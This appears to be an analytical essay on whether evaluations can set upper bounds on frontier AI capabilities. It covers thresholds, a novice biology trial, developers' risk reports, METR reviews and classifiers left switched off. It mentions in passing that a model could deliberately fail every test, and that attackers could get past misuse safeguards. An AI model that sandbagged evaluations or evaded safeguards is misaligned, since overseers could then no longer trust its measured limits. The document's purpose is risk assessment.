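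An alert threshold works only if the gap between it and the danger point is at least as large as the progress models make between tests. Suppose the danger point is a score of 60%, scores rise by 2 points a month, and the company tests every three months. An alert at 54% is then just early enough. If progress triples, scores rise by 18 points between tests, and the alert would have to be at 42%. A company that bases the gap on the average pace of progress will get its warning late when progress speeds up.

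### The novice laboratory trial

Mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 had done well on written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether a model can help a beginner keep cells alive in a dish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a later randomized trial of whether such models could help novices as much as their test scores suggested. The trial had 153 novices work in a laboratory. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group.

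Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the clearest gap in cell culture (69% against 55%), but none of those differences was significant either.

This is better evidence about real-world help than any benchmark, because it measures what people managed to do. But it does not show that the AI gave no help. With only nine completions in total, a standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the AI could have cut the chance of finishing by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. The researchers got a somewhat tighter range by pooling the individual tasks. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62).

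So the trial sets a rough upper bound on how much these models helped novices on average. A tenfold average improvement would be very hard to reconcile with the results. Whether a factor of 2.6 would be tolerable depends on how many people would try and how likely they would be to succeed without help.

An average can also obscure the people who matter most, those who are unusually good at getting help from an AI model. If one novice in 50 has this skill, a group of 77 would include none of them 21% of the time, and one or two would barely change the group's average. The trial also measured the results novices got by using the models as they chose, which may be far below the best results anyone could get.

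A trial of this kind can test whether an earlier precaution was excessive, but it is also too slow to support a decision to release the next model. This one ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

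### What caution costs

If the trial's central result is right, the safeguards of mid-2025 prevented little harm at the time and inconvenienced people with legitimate questions. This inconvenience became more visible with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. When they trigger, a weaker model answers instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests that triggered them were harmless.

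Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

A cut that large does not necessarily increase the danger much. If the safeguards interrupt 10,000 of every million sessions, and 10 of the million are malicious, then at least 99.9% of the interrupted sessions are harmless. Reducing the interruptions to 1,500 lets 8,500 more sessions continue, with no loss of safety if none of the 10 malicious sessions are among them. The company has to test whether any are, because ordinary traffic contains so few real attackers.

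In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic chose what the Fable 5.1 system card calls "a wider safety margin" because the model was better at hacking. The company accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. The card's summary does not specify how wide the margin is.

Anthropic reduces the burden of its safety margin partly by offering the same model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to vetted users. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes separate application programmes for life scientists and cybersecurity workers. This helps users who pass the vetting, but it also means the safety margin depends partly on how well the vetting works.

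### The biology rule-outs of 2026

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having crossed the first biology threshold, CB-1, which concerns known weapons. The dispute has moved to CB-2, which a model reaches if it can replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic has ruled this out for each new model so far, but it called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same judgment for Mythos 5.1 with some uncertainty. Between the two decisions, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the definition of the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the new definition covers only whether a model can stand in for scarce experts, and worries that it leaves out other routes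 to the same weapon.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which 32 people worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, or about 120 hours at eight hours a day, compared with the 16-hour limit in the exercise. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days.

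But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and running analyses but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. These results are decent evidence that it could not yet replace an expert.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can calculate the margin. A score of 3 might be far below the threshold or just under it. The score is also only the best result so far from a small number of teams, so it is weak evidence of a limit on what the model could help someone do. A government programme would have more people and more time, and might score higher.

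Anthropic's treatment of uncertainty also seems to have changed. It applied the next set of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a capability. For the Mythos models, it acknowledged uncertainty but still concluded that they fall short of CB-2. These decisions could be consistent if Anthropic was less uncertain in 2026, or if the existing safeguards already covered much of the risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether they are consistent unless Anthropic publishes a confidence level.

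### Safeguards that were switched off

Safeguard failure, the Code's third source of error, has occurred in practice. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its biology classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

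About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with screening too weak to stop even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many dangerous conversations one model would miss among 133 million exchanges.

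The company had adopted the safeguards because it could not put an upper bound on the model's capability. For this group of users, the safeguards provided no margin from the start. An estimate of how well the classifiers resist clever prompts would not have included the chance that the classifiers weren't running. The failure probability used in the Eurocodes likewise excludes gross human error.

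Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also retroactively changed one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low". By the Code's standard, Anthropic should include that correction in the record it uses to set its next safety margin.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic comes closest to a numerical margin in its threshold for AI research. In the company's worst case, AI improves AI in a compounding loop, with gains within a year equivalent to 1,000 to 10 billion times more computing power. Anthropic set its threshold far below that, at a doubling of the pace of progress, which it calls a potential early warning.

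Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the wording that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. The words "or expect" mean the company doesn't have to wait for the doubling to show up in its data.

The August report concluded that the models it covered, up to 15 July, had not reached the threshold. One piece of evidence was CoBench, a test in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Two more gains of the same size would close the remaining 22-point margin. On the company's general capability index, Model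 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. A limit based on that index would have missed most of the improvement in research ability.

In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in a second filing, on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had probably not reached the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

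Mowshowitz disagrees with the system card's conclusion and thinks the threshold had been met. Declaring it met on the basis of expectation was still the right way to use a safety margin. A company that waited for its measurements to show a clear doubling would have lost some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

### METR's reviews

METR had questioned Anthropic's reasoning for months. In a review of the February risk report, METR (2026) found inadequate support for Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. Models had already reached the top of the relevant tests, so that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR also noted that much of the other evidence was not public. Sixteen answers are a weak basis for an upper bound, because even if all 16 people had said that a model could not do their job, up to 17% of similar staff might have disagreed,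 at 95% confidence. METR's earlier work had also shown that people answer such questions poorly.

For the August report, METR got much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week investigation in which the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the report had understated the acceleration and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

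METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The last column of this table applies that share to the increase above the old pace.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Pace if only AI's share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
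| Central | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Upper end | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |

A company that plans for the upper end would conclude that the speed-up has reached a doubling, even if it counts only AI's share, while one that uses the central estimate would not. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the total speed-up was already above 2.

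The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025, may also differ from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

Access made a large difference to what METR could find. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers with only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they cannot discover that a figure is too low. Anthropic could redact both published reviews. It removed nothing from the lighter one but heavily redacted the METR assessment of acceleration.

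It is unclear how much time the early warning leaves. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers would have to find better methods about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding those methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10, because the easiest discoveries are made first, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

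These figures depend on a very simple model of research, and Cotra calls them very uncertain. But if they are roughly right and the gains compound, the time between a doubling and the worst case could be much shorter than the gap in orders of magnitude suggests.

Anthropic had planned to complete several protections by the time it reached the threshold. They include ambitious new security against the best-resourced attackers, and logs of all critical AI development, with an AI system checking the logs for threats. The company also wants its own testers to become better at breaking its safeguards than everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. In August, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to completing these protections.

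## Where the bounds held, where they failed, and whether testing can supply one

This table compares nine attempts to put a limit on something nobody could observe directly. The last of them is developers' own safety margins.

| Case | What the bound was meant to limit | Where it came from | What it depended on | What exceeded it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable maximum flood | Rain and flooding at a dam | Recorded storms, scaled up for moisture and moved to the site | The records including a storm about as powerful as any can be | Hurricane Harvey, by 4.4% after the moisture adjustment |
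| Maximum credible earthquake | Magnitude on a fault | Fault length and past slip | Ruptures stopping at the assumed boundaries | Tohoku, with over 30 times the seismic moment of the official maximum |
| Scaling-law envelope | How low a larger model's loss could go | All curves that fit the smaller models about equally well | The right formula | A true loss of 0.045, in invented data, against a lowest value of 0.120 |
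| Cap on pretraining loss | Capability | A limit that developers would enforce | Later training adding little | o3, which scored 22 points above GPT-4o at nearly the same loss |
| Rare-event statistics | How often a model gives harmful answers | Long runs of harmless answers, or a fitted tail | Users' queries resembling the testers' | An attacker who picks the worst query |
| Cyber ranges | How far a model gets in an attack | The furthest point it reached in tests | The stated tools and token budget, and no human help | A bigger budget or a skilled helper |
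| Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss | What other people could turn the model into | OpenAI's own attempt | A team at least as good as the attackers | A better team, or a newer method |
| Forecasting tournaments | Future benchmark scores | The top of forecasters' intervals | Progress staying within the range they imagined | 50.3% on MATH, where they expected 12.7% |
| Rules and developers' decisions | Risk from a model in use | Tests and expert judgment | Safeguards that are switched on | Biology classifiers that were off for 11 months on some platforms |

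The worst failures came from possibilities the analysts had left out, such as an earthquake rupture across Japan's zone boundaries, so more data of the same kind would have helped little. Bounds are easier to defend on narrower questions, such as how large an earthquake to expect within 50 years or how often one fixed model misbehaves on one kind of query.

A shared cap on loss would restrict some companies more than others. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers their loss per token, so the same cap would stop Anthropic sooner. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

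### How floods and faults differ from models

AI models improve because people work on them full-time, and a published score gives those people something to beat, as in Google's Naptime project, whereas building a bigger spillway does not make storms worse. The physical size of faults also rules out the most extreme earthquakes, though the evidence for a similar limit on rainfall is poor. The only comparable limits on AI are far above the capability levels that worry anyone.

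Engineers also have longer records than AI developers. The Japanese earthquake catalogue goes back to the year 684, while Anthropic released its first Claude model in 2023. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, accept that a good track record could justify some confidence in capability forecasts, but warn that there may not be many generations of models before one is dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that a method's bounds fail less than 5% of the time, a developer needs 59 models in a row without a failure. At one new model every two and a half months, that takes about twelve years, and developers would have replaced the method by then.

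AI capability is easier to bound than storms in one respect, because testers can run the same model thousands of times, change one condition and run it again, whereas nobody can repeat the storm of 1913. Repeated testing helps set bounds for a model that already exists, but it helps much less with the next one.

### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

A completed task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failed one shows only that the model failed that time, with that setup. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds at all, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model.

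They add that a model can learn from the material in front of it while it works. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might look safe, then learn what it lacks partway through the task. They are more hopeful about misuse, where testers need to find only what human attackers could find. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human has discovered, and testers cannot train it to reveal a skill they have no examples of.

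Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the lower-bound idea into a formal model. They rank dangers on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. They assume no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y, for a system whose true level is Y, is:

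P = exp(−k × (Y − y))

Here k is the sensitivity of the tests. Bova and colleagues' results correspond to a k of 2 for good tests and 0.5 for weaker ones, with a danger threshold at level 5. A system at level 6 escapes detection 14% of the time with the good tests and 61% with the weaker ones. Even at level 10, the weaker tests miss the crossing 8% of the time. If the testers also lack the resources to cover dangers above level 6, so that sensitivity there drops to 0.1, the miss rate at level 10 rises to about 40%.

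The same formula can produce an upper bound. Suppose the tests detect nothing above level 3. Setting P to 5% gives a highest plausible level of 3 + 3/k. With the good tests this is 4.5, which is below the threshold, but with the weaker ones it is 9, which is far above it, even though the test result is the same. So a test that the model fails can put an upper bound on the model's capability if we know how sensitive the test is. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody knows this, and Bova and colleagues agree that measuring it accurately will usually be hard.

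The formula also assumes that a very dangerous system would set off the milder tests too. Barnett and Thiergart question this in *Declare and Justify*. A model might reach a dangerous result without using the skills tested, or gain the warning-sign skill and the dangerous one at the same time. A model could also deliberately fail every test, which would make the sensitivity zero.

Much of the table supports them. Reinforcement learning took o3 well past GPT-4o, and bigger token budgets kept raising scores on cyber tasks. But "cannot" is too strong for some useful questions. Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves on one kind of query, and the trial with novices put one on how much help people got on average. Neither bounds what a determined expert could get out of the model, so the argument holds for that question.

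### Bounds under fixed conditions

Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. The bound applies to one measure of risk in one deployment, such as the number of backdoors a model might insert into a company's code each month. Clymer asks that neither the model nor its surroundings change during the deployment.

When conditions change, the developer tests again. The testers have to stay ahead of a lone terrorist, not every researcher in the world, and they can do this because they can read the same published methods as that person. This works only while the weights are secure on the developer's servers.

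OpenAI's test of gpt-oss fits this description for amateur attackers, but only until the company released the weights. Actual conditions can also differ from those specified, as with AISI's setup error and Anthropic's inactive classifiers. Retesting the model would not have revealed the inactive classifiers, because the fault was in the deployment.

Even a sound argument from inability may stop holding as models become more capable. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates such arguments as potentially strong but says they scale weakly. It is easy to believe that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could not cause a catastrophe. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as copying itself across the internet at a profit, and a perfect test would then show that it is dangerous.

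### A limit on the upper 95% value

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research distinguishes two things people might want from a test. One is a strict guarantee, close to a mathematical proof, that a model will never do something, whatever methods people invent later, which he does not think is achievable. The other is a probability distribution for what the model can do, with the developer agreeing to treat the model differently if the upper 95% value crosses a set level.

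To get such a distribution, testers would record the effort they had put into elicitation, perhaps $1 million and ten person-years. They would then predict what 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much effort would achieve, allow for better methods, and correct the prediction using their past errors. Elicitation may not follow a regular trend, but researchers can find out by collecting the data, and an irregular trend would be a reason for more caution.

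Forecasters' ranges for benchmarks were about right in 2025 but often too low in 2021. Nobody has yet published the kind of elicitation record that Hobbhahn's proposal needs.

The proposal would still improve on current practice, because outsiders would know beforehand which results count as exceeding the limit. Its weakness is the 95%, which lets about one in twenty models at the limit exceed it. That error rate is tolerable if the limit is an early warning set well below the danger point, but not if it is the danger point itself.

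### Central estimates with frequent retesting

Another response is to give up on the worst case, make the best central estimate possible and keep checking it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach at a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about five hours. Opus 4.6, released ten or eleven weeks after Opus 4.5, reached about 12. In early March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative.

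The forecast was poor, but that became clear in less than two months. If median forecasts are sound, five independent results will all exceed them only 3% of the time, so a forecaster who is consistently too low will soon find out. Extreme bounds give much less feedback. A bound that claims a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, but really fails 1 time in 100, would survive five models 95% of the time.

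A worst case also has no natural limit. Someone can always suggest that a team with ten times the money would get more out of a model, and then say the same about a team with a hundred times the money. Any stopping point is somewhat arbitrary, like the cap of 1.5 in dam design.

Retesting can also reduce the margin a developer needs. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues treat any measured capability as a lower bound, but say that safety buffers might be smaller if developers keep monitoring a model and respond to what they find. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows for more frequent tests if progress makes its buffer inadequate.

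The margin still has to cover progress between tests. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it should have grown by a factor of about 1.5 in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It grew by about 2.4, though both measurements are noisy. A later test also doesn't help if a model has already done serious damage inside the company. Retesting suits harms that develop slowly and that the developer can still reverse.

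### When a safe bound is too wide to use

Any bound wide enough to be safe might therefore rule out every useful model. The allowances needed to cover past elicitation gaps, or the surprise on MATH, come close to ruling them all out.

Better tests would narrow the range, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) considers adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. It estimates that having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Models might also master the tasks before they were ready. The post predicts that by mid-2027, at the current pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

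The best reply is to limit access and consequences instead. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes a developer that measures how much effort it takes to get round its safeguards, then uses that measurement to estimate how much the model would add to the risk of misuse.

Suppose 1,000 people a year want a model's help with a weapon, but only 20 of them put in the work needed to get past the safeguards. If suppliers' checks stop 95% of those 20 from buying the materials, one person a year obtains them. This calculation already assumes that the model gives all 20 perfect help, so it doesn't require an upper bound on capability. Fukushima's owners could likewise have moved the generators uphill without working out how large a tsunami could be.

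But the safeguards now need their own bound. If one of the 20 publishes a shortcut, all 1,000 may get past the model's safeguards, and 50 of them would then get past the suppliers. A more capable model might also help people deceive the suppliers, which would weaken both barriers at once. The reply is still good, because a developer can watch for published shortcuts and fix them, and checks on materials work even against people who have their own copy of the model. The reply is much weaker when the model can defeat the controls by itself.

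### A decision where the two figures disagree

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 60 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with the central estimate of 12 hours. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer that required stronger safeguards for any model able to complete 40-hour tasks would apply them to Opus 4.6 if it went by the upper bound, but not if it went by the central estimate.

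The right choice depends on what each mistake would cost. These costs are invented, and they assume that the safeguards work.

| Decision | Cost if the true figure is below 40 hours | Cost if it is above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguards | Nothing | $1 billion in expected harm |
| Add the safeguards | $20 million in delays and blocked work | $20 million |

If 60 hours is the top of a 95% interval, and the uncertainty above 12 hours follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 7% chance that the true figure exceeds 40 hours. Releasing without safeguards then has an expected cost of $70 million, so the developer should spend the $20 million, even though the safeguards will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

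The safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance of exceeding the threshold is greater than their cost divided by the cost of the harm, a ratio of 2% here. The developer should therefore compare the threshold with the 98th percentile, about 65 hours. The median would be the right figure only if the harm cost twice as much as the safeguards.

Caution costs the developer less than it appears to, for two reasons. First, if the best models' figure doubles every four months, the central estimate will pass 40 hours in about seven months, so the developer would mostly be paying early for safeguards it would soon need anyway. Second, the developer could run more tests. If these confirmed the 12-hour estimate and halved its uncertainty on the logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 40 hours would fall to about 0.2%, and the developer could skip the safeguards for now.

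The 7% could be anywhere from 0.7% to 33%, given the possible 2.3-fold bias in time horizons that ErnestScribbler found, and the 2% cut-off lies inside that range. With harm of $1 billion, the safeguards are still justified across most of that range. If the harm were $50 million, the cut-off would be 40%, and the developer could reasonably go by the central estimate.
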